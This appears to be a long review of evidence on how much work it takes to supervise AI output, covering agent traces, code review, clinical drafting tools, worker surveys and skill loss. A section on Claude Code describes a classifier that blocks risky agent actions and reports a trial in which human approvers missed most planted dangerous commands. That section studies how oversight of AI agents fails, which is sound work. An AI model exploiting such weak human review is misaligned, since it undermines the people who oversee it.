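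*Cocoa* (2024) tested an agent that shares a research plan with its user. Inspecting the output took more time than any other activity, both with that agent and with a more ordinary one. With the ordinary agent, it took 54% of the time the researchers categorised. Communication also takes effort. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite Collaborative Gym, a test environment in which communication errors occurred in 65% of cases with real users.

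| Study | Unaided comparison? | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, all three studies | No | How well people find an agent's errors |
| *Cocoa* | No | How people divide their time between planning and checking |
| Anupam and colleagues | No | Where agents fail in their users' judgement |
| Kodandaram and colleagues | No | How an agent performs in blind people's daily computer use |
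| Colazzo and Anzillotti | No | Problems that one low-vision user met |
| Peng and colleagues, comparison of agents | No | What pausing for the user's choices costs and gains |
| Peng and colleagues, follow-up sessions | Yes, 4 people | Time and success with a screen reader alone |
| Ou and colleagues | Yes, 3 researchers | Number of actions, but not time or effort |
| Chang and colleagues | Yes, 30 people | Workload on a spreadsheet task |

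These studies provide evidence that agents reduce the burden in two situations. They can save blind and low-vision people a lot of time, and they can make tedious work feel easier when the result is simple to check. For sighted people browsing the web, the evidence shows that the work shifts from clicking to planning and checking. None of the studies measures whether the total work falls when people check carefully enough to catch the errors.

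Participants in the third trace study took almost four minutes to judge an answer, and they missed nearly half of the wrong ones. With this kind of checking, an agent would save time only on tasks that take longer by hand than roughly four minutes plus the time to write the request and repair any errors. The aquarium question probably takes a few minutes by hand, so the agent would save little. A search through dozens of apartment listings could take an hour, so the agent could save much more time, but a four-minute review would probably miss more errors.

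### What newer agents change

The agents in these studies are older than the ones people use now. CowPilot and the second trace study used GPT-4o, and the third trace study used GPT-5. A current agent would be more likely to find the youth ticket price and scroll to the end of a recipe list, so an error rate of 10 in 12 is a poor guide to today's products. With fewer errors, people would also spend less time on repairs.

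Human reviewers' weaknesses are less likely to disappear. A sensible plan will still reassure them when one of its steps has gone wrong. Reviewers may even do worse, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In the trace studies, at least half of the answers were wrong, and participants knew their job was to judge them.

Some assumptions will become less of a problem as agents get access to more information. An agent that can read a family's email may know that they live in Seattle and tick the residency box. But if the family has just moved to Oregon, the agent would tick the box wrongly and not flag the error. It also can't look up which days the family will want to visit if they haven't decided.

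Better agents also make each review less worthwhile. Suppose a review takes four minutes and catches half of all errors. If half of the agent's answers are wrong, as in the third trace study, the user catches one error for every 16 minutes of checking. If only one answer in 20 is wrong, catching one error takes 160 minutes. Someone ordering a pizza could sensibly skip the review, but someone booking nonrefundable flights might still want to check the dates.

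## Records from deployed systems

Most of the experiments lasted minutes or hours, and the participants knew they were in a study. Companies and hospitals that use AI keep logs of ordinary work, such as which prompts users approve, who reviews a change to a program, and how long a doctor keeps a patient's message open. These logs can cover months of use and far more output than participants could review in a laboratory, so they can reveal habits that take longer than a single session to form.

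Logs from deployed systems can't show how much attention a reviewer paid. If a developer approves a change after ten minutes, the log looks the same whether the developer read every line or spent nine of those minutes answering email. The logs also contain only the errors that somebody noticed, whereas researchers running an experiment know which outputs are wrong.

### Permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the approval fatigue that followed. Users could avoid the prompts by isolating the agent from the rest of their system, which takes work to set up, or by turning off all the checks, which is usually unsafe.

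In August 2026, the company made a third option, auto mode, the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An automated classifier checks each action in the user's place and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts. Users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they were willing to object, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a permission prompt does.

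Permission settings are better evidence of habit. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study and knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run even if approved. The published counts imply the following breakdown.

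| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. Requiring both to approve each action would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%, because the testers stopped just 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of the ones it caught.

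Their catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the way baggage screeners miss more targets when targets are rare, but people who click through prompts quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain some of the drop.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the announcement doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the trial. The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code.

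Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and used an AI model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Flagged sessions are unusual, and users chose their own mode, so these percentages do not represent the risk in an ordinary session.

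The prompts seem to have achieved little for the effort they took, though the announcement doesn't measure that effort. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, each takes five seconds to read and approve, and people catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones. They would review about 7,350 prompts for each dangerous one they caught, which would take around ten hours. Removing most of the prompts saves that time and could make the remaining ones more effective if fewer of them were harmless. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

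### Time spent managing agents

A user who no longer approves each step can run several agents at once. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) used the company's employment records, AI logs and calendars to study how this affected work there. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively worked six times as many hours as the employees did, assuming each employee worked a 40-hour week.

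Wilmers and colleagues call the job of looking after these agents "meta-work". 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account of the study, reports that its share of interactive Claude sessions rose from about 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The definition appears in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary. An automatic classifier read a sample of 2,000 one-line descriptions of chats and decided whether each was about the task itself or about one of the following:

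- writing skills, which are reusable instructions for Claude
- writing plans or reviews for other agents
- building dashboards for agents' work, or monitoring it
- documenting ways of working

This category is narrower than supervising. An employee who spends an afternoon with Claude correcting a contract that an agent drafted is working on the contract, so the session should not count. Reading that people do outside a Claude session does not count either. The 22% is a share of sessions, and the share of working time people spend checking could be much higher or lower.

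The rise also doesn't show that managing agents replaced other work. If someone went from 100 sessions a month to 200 while the share of meta-work rose from 10% to 22%, their sessions on other tasks would still have increased from 90 to 156.

Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to a securities filing by Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Together, the two figures suggest that engineers there now write little code by hand but still use most of their sessions for particular tasks. Those sessions are also supervision, because the engineers spend them telling Claude what to build, answering its questions and reading its output.

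How much of the output they read is unknown, but it can't be all of it. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the study's estimates of the hours an employee would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
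| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of the text. Much of it is probably not worth reading, as with the failed attempts and routine steps in a browsing agent's trace, but a person or a program has to pick out the parts that are.

The agents did little to help people tell which requests were urgent. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as they report a cut finger. Hochstein connects this to an older idea from automation research, that a good machine teammate needs some model of what the people around it are doing. Some employees had set up an agent to sort the other agents' requests.

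*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents in the study spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. This figure alone doesn't show that users were overloaded, because an agent also waits when its user has gone to a meeting. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether idle agents matter to the business. An idle agent requires no effort from its user unless it interrupts them.

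Repairs may be taking up less of people's time. In a separate analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months. Wilmers and colleagues also compared agent-written and handwritten code that the same person committed to the same part of the codebase in the same month. They found that the agent-written code was deleted or reversed within 90 days about as often as the handwritten code.

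### Code review

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change becomes part of the program. Software companies keep these requests for years, which makes them the longest records of people checking AI output.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told the developers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. They reached that target in the tenth month, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

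Each reviewer then handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The requests were also larger, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more requests than people did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved requests without commenting. Such approvals can come from careful reviewers who found nothing wrong or from tired ones.

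The share of changes that developers later reversed or had to fix stayed flat. He et al. treat the company as an unusually favourable case because its developers could use AI without spending limits, so other firms may gain less.

The evidence from public projects is less consistent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people. Developers seem to have trusted agents at first and then begun treating their code like anyone else's.

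Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if the developer who asked the agent for a change counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. For 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the change, compared with 21.5% for changes written by people. Counting the developer as the author seems more useful in one respect for judging whether supervision works, because a person who forgot to mention a requirement to the agent may forget it again when checking.

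Agent-written changes were also merged several times faster and drew less discussion per line. Time to merge includes the wait before anyone opens the request, which may be most of it, so faster merging doesn't show that people read faster.

A second dataset covers projects that received pull requests from both agents and people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 71% of agent-written pull requests had a recorded review, a slightly higher share than for those written by people. It breaks down the reviewed pull requests as follows.

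| Who reviewed the change | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| People and AI | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| People only | 8.1% | 25.2% |

These figures imply that people reviewed about 30% of all agent-written pull requests, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' figure for early 2026 implies that people reviewed about 86% of merged ones. The two analyses used different samples and definitions, and a project's maintainers may read a change without leaving a record of it. Anyone who quotes a single percentage of "unreviewed" AI code should say what it measures.

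About 26% of people's review comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on changes written by people. A reviewer who once explained a problem to a colleague now often tells an agent to fix it, which combines checking the work with giving the next instructions.

An AI reviewer could reduce the work of code review, but it also writes comments that people have to read. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer with projects that did not. After adoption, maintainers, the people responsible for a project, reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests, or about a quarter more comments in total. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) similarly found that developers who used AI reviewers had no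 less difficulty keeping up. Neither result shows whether the extra comments exposed errors that people would have missed, which would make some of the added reading worthwhile.

### Patient messages and clinical notes

Hospitals' electronic records log reading and writing separately, so they can show work shifting from one to the other. In 2023, some hospitals began testing software that drafts a reply to a patient's message for a clinician to edit or discard.

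In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that physicians at UC San Diego Health spent 21.8% longer reading messages when they had access to AI-drafted replies. Their replies were 17.9% longer, and the time they took to reply did not change significantly, so the drafts saved them no time. The physicians had to read both the patient's message and the draft, much like translators who correct machine translations. Patients may have benefited from the longer replies.

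At Stanford, clinicians used the drafts for about 20% of replies, according to *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia and colleagues, 2024). Their reading and writing times did not change significantly, but their average score on a workload questionnaire fell from about 61 to 47, and they reported less exhaustion. In the chatbot experiment with simple tasks, reported effort also fell while time changed little. Neither hospital assigned the drafts at random, and clinicians who volunteer for a new tool may expect it to help.

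Note-taking is a more promising use. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or their usual way of working. Relative to the usual way of working, the time physicians spent in notes fell 9.5% with Nabla. The difference with DAX Copilot was 1.7% and not statistically significant.

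Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If the whole 9.5% saving came from those visits, those notes took about a third less time on average. But doctors may have picked the visits where they expected the scribe to help most, so using it in every visit might not save as much time per note.

AI drafts probably help more with notes than with messages, because notes take longer to write and are easier to check. A doctor who has just seen a patient can check the draft from memory instead of looking anything up. This advantage fades if the doctor leaves the notes until evening. Physicians in the trial reported occasional inaccuracies that mattered clinically, and the time log doesn't show whether a doctor checked a good note quickly or signed it without reading.

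### Why records and experiments can disagree

The company records show much larger gains in output than most of the experiments. One reason is that AI models have improved since METR measured its 19% slowdown in early 2025. Another is that the records and the experiments measure different things. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with an agent, but the user has to attend to the agent for only half of that time. Someone who runs two agents side by side finishes two tasks in 119 minutes instead of 200. The company's log would show 68% more output, even though a trial that timed single tasks would show a slowdown.

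A developer who works this way has no idle time left and has to switch between tasks. Task times and pull request counts would not show how tiring that is.

The records also look more reassuring about errors than the experiments do. In the experiments on code, reviewers missed more than half of the faults, yet at the company He and colleagues studied, the rate of reversals and fixes stayed flat while review became thinner. That could happen if the code improved while reviewers caught a smaller share of its faults. If 10% of changes have a fault and reviewers catch half of them, 5% of changes are released with a fault. If AI reduces the fault rate to 6.25% but overworked reviewers catch only a fifth, the result is still 5%.

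A flat rate also means more faults when output doubles. If developers reverse 2% of changes, an engineer who goes from 100 changes a year to 200 will have four reversals instead of two. Developers can only reverse a faulty change after somebody notices the fault. The billing code that ignored refunds passed its automatic checks, so it would count as a success in a company's records until a customer complained.

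## Surveys of workers: hours, fatigue and who does the checking

Researchers can use surveys to ask reviewers how tired they are and how much checking they do outside the AI tool, neither of which a company's logs record. Surveys also cover far more occupations than the experiments do. But the answers depend on memory and judgement, and people in experiments overestimated the time AI had saved them even when they had just recorded it.

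### Less effort, but more of it on checking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described real tasks they had done with it, giving 936 usable examples. For each example, they rated how much effort six kinds of thinking took compared with working without AI. The percentages for each kind of thinking exclude examples where participants considered it irrelevant.

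| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Understanding and organising ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Participants also explained their ratings in writing. From these explanations, the researchers identified three shifts in effort:

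- **From gathering information to verifying it.** A lawyer who asked ChatGPT for relevant laws had to check them by hand, because it tended to make things up to support his argument.
- **From solving problems to integrating answers.** One participant had to alter AI-written code so much to fit his existing code that it was "more effort than just doing it myself".
- **From carrying out a task to overseeing it.** People spent effort on turning their intentions into prompts, steering the AI and judging whether the result was good enough.

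AI can reduce the total effort a task takes while increasing the amount of checking. Suppose a market report takes 50 minutes of gathering information and 10 minutes of verifying it. With AI, the same report would take 10 minutes of gathering and 20 of verifying. The total time falls by half, but verification time doubles, and its share of the work rises from a sixth to two thirds.

Even checking seems to have become easier for most participants, though, since only 16% of the ratings for evaluation went up. Similarly, 111 participants wrote that AI had made information easier to find, while 56 mentioned having to verify it. The shift towards checking was therefore probably more often a change in how people divided their effort than an increase in how much they checked.

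A lower rating can also mean that people checked less, and the survey can't distinguish a quick check from a skipped one. Lee and colleagues point out that participants may have done the same thinking with help, left it to the AI, or thought less. Some also confused an easier task with easier thinking, especially when they were happy with the answer.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the AI could do the task, that they could do it themselves, and that they could evaluate the AI's output.

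Lee and colleagues used a logistic regression to relate these ratings to critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in the AI roughly halved the odds of critical thinking (coefficient −0.69, $e^{-0.69} \approx 0.50$), which would lower a 50% chance to 33%. The odds rose by about 30% with each extra point of confidence in oneself and by about 36% with each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output.

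People with more confidence in the AI also reported less effort for five of the six kinds of thinking. People with more confidence in themselves reported slightly more effort when they applied and evaluated the AI's answers, perhaps because they noticed more that needed changing.

The survey didn't measure whether the AI was right, so it can't establish whether the link with confidence in the AI reflects complacency. People may have trusted the AI most on tasks it did well, where a light check was enough. Fifty-five participants said they had skipped critical thinking because a task was trivial. The researchers don't claim that confidence caused the difference.

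Six of the seven researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells AI tools, although the results don't make those tools look good. News coverage has made the findings sound worse than they were. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* states that frequent users' cognitive function had "atrophied", but the survey didn't test anyone's abilities. The word appears in the paper's summary of Bainbridge's 1983 argument.

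### What "AI brain fry" measures

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies about AI and mental strain. It introduces the term "AI brain fry" for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Workers described a buzzing feeling, mental fog and headaches.

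Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran this study with researchers from the University of California, Riverside, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). People often call it a Harvard study because it appeared in *Harvard Business Review*, a management magazine, and The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry* describes it as published "in HBS", the abbreviation for Harvard Business School. The distinction matters because BCG advises companies on adopting AI, as The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* points out.

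The survey gave AI users the definition and asked whether they had ever experienced such fatigue, and 14% said yes. Respondents had to judge the cause themselves, so someone with a headache after a day of meetings and chatbots would have to blame the chatbots before answering yes. Because the question covered any past experience, one bad afternoon counted as much as daily exhaustion. The 14% is therefore the share of respondents who recognised themselves in a description, which is weaker evidence than a measured rate of a condition.

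Workers whose AI tools needed a lot of direct monitoring reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose tools needed little. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives reading and interpreting AI-written text as an example of high oversight, and an agent completing administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. Fatigue was also higher among people who said AI had increased their workload.

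Percentages like these are hard to interpret because they depend on how the scale is numbered. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, an average of 3.42 is 14% higher than an average of 3. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 4, the difference would be 21%.

The study also compares close oversight with light oversight, and jobs in which AI output needs close reading may have been more demanding to begin with. It doesn't compare close oversight with doing the work by hand, so even if close oversight causes fatigue, it could still be less tiring than the work it replaces. In the spreadsheet experiment by Chang and colleagues, people reported a lower workload when they supervised an agent than when they did everything themselves.

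Workers who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores but no less mental fatigue, according to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds*. Burnout scores mostly reflect physical and emotional exhaustion, while mental fatigue comes from overtaxed attention and working memory. Giving up dull work may leave people happier but still busy with tasks that require thought. Gabriella Kellerman, one of the researchers, says in UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it’s affecting your business* that people with brain fry did not have burnout.

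Other working conditions were at least as closely linked to fatigue as oversight was. Fatigue scores were 28% lower among people who felt their organisation valued work-life balance, and 15% lower among those whose managers took time to answer questions about AI. Mood may explain part of all these links, since someone unhappy at work may give worse ratings to their employer, their workload and their energy. Researchers can't separate these explanations with a survey that questions people only once.

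Workers with brain fry scored 39% higher when they reported how often they made major mistakes, according to Search Engine Journal. The Work Forward describes this as a 39% increase in major errors that brain fry "generates", but the figure is based on workers' own reports, not a count of errors. The cause might also run the other way, because making a serious mistake could leave someone feeling overwhelmed.

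Workers' ratings of their own productivity rose with the number of AI tools they used, up to three, and fell with four or more. People who use four tools may have more fragmented jobs, or may have added a fourth because the other three weren't working, so three may not be the limit, although The Decoder presents it that way.

### Where Glean's 6.4 hours go

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) is a report from the Work AI Institute at Glean, a company that sells AI software to businesses. It surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the US, the UK and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. They spent an average of 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", the report's term for making AI usable.

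People Matters' *Botsitting and botshitting* describes botsitting as time spent supervising, reviewing and correcting AI output, but workers spend the largest part of that time before there is any output to review.

| Activity | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI context it lacks | 2.3 |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 |
| Debugging its mistakes | 1.7 |
| Other work, such as cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 |

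The first three rows roughly match the instructing, checking and repairing terms in the break-even formula. Checking and repairing together take 3.9 hours. Workers spent about as long using AI to produce work as on all of this supporting work, and somewhat less on learning the tools and building agents.

The same workers said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* concludes that more than half of this time "comes back in another form". The net saving is about 4.6 hours if the workers ignored the 6.4 hours of supporting work when they estimated their savings, but the full 11 hours if they had already subtracted it.

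The 11 hours may not be a direct estimate of time. Workers also said that AI automated 27% of their output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. If the 11 hours was calculated from that percentage, the calculation assumes that the automated work would have taken as much time per unit of output as the rest, which is doubtful if people hand over the quickest tasks first.

People who said that AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on supporting work, compared with 33% for those who benefited least. But people who felt worn out by AI also spent more of their time this way than others did (43% versus 34%). Careful supervision may be both useful and tiring, so a company that tried to minimise the time spent on it could end up with worse work.

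In the headline of its press release, *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (Glean, 2026), Glean blames "lack of context" for the loss of these gains. That conclusion is particularly convenient for Glean, whose software connects AI to a company's internal information. Half of the workers whose AI tools couldn't reach the information they needed felt worn out by AI, compared with 18% of those whose tools could. Better access to information may well help, but companies that provide it may also have better managers and training. The sample also leans towards senior people, technology companies and frequent AI users, so 6.4 hours is probably too high for a typical office worker.

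### Work passed on to colleagues

Someone who skips a check saves $v$ minutes in the break-even formula, but the loss $L$ may fall on whoever receives the work. In September 2025, researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab named the product of such skipped checks "workslop". They defined it as AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to advance a task (quoted in Fortune, 2025), and their report said it "transfers the effort from creator to receiver" (quoted in Gizmodo).

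According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% of 1,150 US desk workers had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took up an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes of their time. 53% admitted to sending it at least sometimes. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that about 40% of workslop comes from coworkers, 18% goes from staff up to their managers, and some goes from managers down. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) also mentions workslop from outside the workplace, sent to health care providers by patients in the form of long AI-written diagnoses based on fitness trackers.

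To report workslop, recipients have to guess that AI produced it. They may blame AI for a colleague's own bad writing, and they won't notice when good work was done with AI. Axios notes that employees were writing poor memos and presentations long before AI. The survey has no figure for how much time people lost to those, so it can't show that the burden has grown.

The survey's numbers are also hard to reconcile. Workers estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop, yet BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee. At $50 an hour, that is less than four hours of an employee's time, or about two incidents. If two incidents made up 15.4% of the work someone received, they would receive only about 13 pieces of work a month.

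BetterUp then multiplies the $186 by 12 months and by 40% of the staff to reach a loss of $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees. This calculation leaves out any time the senders saved.

Hinds and colleagues found that each incident took much less time. In their survey, 77% of workers had corrected or redone AI-assisted work in the past month, and each incident took about 19 to 23 minutes on average, depending on how much the person used AI. They asked about any work that needed correcting, so their average probably includes many small fixes that would not count as workslop.

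They also report that 69% of AI users admit to "botshitting", which they define as delivering AI-generated work that one hasn't verified, doesn't understand or couldn't defend. But the count includes everyone who uses unapproved AI tools, even if they check every word. A more relevant figure is the 39% who sometimes deliver AI-assisted work they haven't fully checked, though some of it may not have needed a full check.

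### Managers, experts and heavy users

Workers can sensibly leave the checking to someone else if that person has agreed to do it. One marketing worker told Lee and colleagues that verification and rewriting were "handled by another part of the team". The company can then plan for the reviewers' time, but a colleague who expects a finished report gets the extra work without warning.

Heavy AI users appear to do much of the correcting and redoing of AI-assisted work. Among workers who spent at least half their working time with AI, 39% did this every week, compared with 20% of light users. Some were presumably fixing their own output, while others may have worked in teams where everybody used AI.

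The evidence is mixed on whether managers carry an extra load. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) surveyed 11,749 white-collar workers in 14 markets. Among regular AI users, 48% of senior leaders said AI had increased their cognitive load, compared with 37% of both managers and employees without managerial duties. Senior leaders were also the most likely to say they enjoyed their work more since adopting AI. In the brain fry study, by contrast, about 9% of people in management and leadership reported the condition, according to ITPro, below the average of 14%.

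Fifty-eight of Lee and colleagues' participants reported trouble inspecting AI answers, for instance because they didn't know the subject well enough. Such answers either go unchecked or go to someone who does know the subject, so experts probably end up with more of the checking. However, none of these surveys followed work from the person who made it to the person who reviewed it.

### Findings that survive

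The best-supported finding is that instructing, checking and correcting AI are now a substantial part of many office jobs. Surveys with different sponsors and questions, in different countries, support this, and in Anthropic's logs people also spend a growing share of their AI sessions managing agents. In BCG's global survey, 52% of workers agreed that AI had increased the time they spent reviewing and correcting AI output, and 25% disagreed.

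That agreement doesn't mean their total work grew. Before people used AI, they spent no time reviewing its output, so anyone who now reviews it at all could truthfully report an increase. The same problem affects a survey of 8,744 people by the company Employment Hero, cited by People Matters, in which 63% of employees said checking AI output had created additional work.

Stronger claims often come from rewording survey answers. In BCG's survey, 47% agreed that their roles had "shifted toward managing and directing AI". BCG's press release (2026) describes people spending more time directing AI than doing the work themselves. Someone whose time directing AI rose from 5% to 15% of the week could agree with the survey statement, but the press release's description wouldn't apply to them.

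The surveys' finding that AI usually makes work feel easier also holds up, because the randomised chatbot experiment found the same. Close oversight of AI could plausibly cause fatigue, given how tiring people find monitoring in the laboratory, but the surveys show only a correlation. They also show only a correlation between handing repetitive work to AI and lower burnout.

Some checking clearly passes to colleagues, but estimates of the time it takes differ by a factor of five or six. The dollar losses calculated from those estimates are unreliable, as is the supposed limit of three tools.

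None of the surveys shows whether AI makes people work more or fewer hours in total. Showing this would require following the same workers before and after they adopt AI, alongside similar workers who don't. An eight-month study of a 200-person US technology firm, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, comes closer because it followed one workplace over time. Rogelberg reports that employees there took on more work, processed more information and had less separation between work and the rest of their lives. But because the study covered only one firm, it is hard to know how much of this would have happened without AI.

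## Effects on skill, and on the ability to review

Workers can report how long they spend checking AI output, but they may not notice if they are getting worse at checking. Discussions of skill loss often combine three claims: people learn less when AI does a task for them, people who already have a skill lose it, and reviewers therefore catch fewer errors. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, testing how well experts do a task without AI doesn't measure how many of an AI's errors they would catch.

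### Learning something new with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to write two short programs with or without an AI assistant. Both programs used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the participants had used Trio before, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and could write a complete solution if asked. Both groups could search the web, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

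Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points, not 17. The gap was statistically significant, but with 26 people in each group, its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was not significant.

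The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the part of the quiz closest to reviewing. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors while writing the programs, compared with one in the AI group, and probably learned from fixing them. Shen and Tamkin had not planned the breakdown by question type in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

They also watched the AI group's screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

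| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
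| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the score of the group without AI. This is weak evidence that asking questions protects learning, because Shen and Tamkin sorted the six patterns by quiz score, and the better half of any group will do well against another group's average. People who ask about concepts may also be more interested or more capable to begin with. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so extra work alone doesn't seem to help.

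The quiz came minutes after the task, and a programmer who understood little on the first day might catch up within a week. Participants knew about the quiz, but the researchers had told them to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, so they had less reason to learn the library than someone who needed it for a job. Agents could reduce learning further, as Shen and Tamkin expect, because chatbot users at least have to think about what to ask, but the trial did not test this.

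AI can also affect how long people keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved their results at first, but when they later worked without it, they did worse and gave up more often. Liu suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. If so, some of the drop may have come from people giving up on problems they could still have solved, rather than from a loss of ability.

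### Experienced doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting adenomas in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Whether the AI was on depended on the date, so the doctors still did some procedures without it.

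In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided procedures (226 of 795). In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

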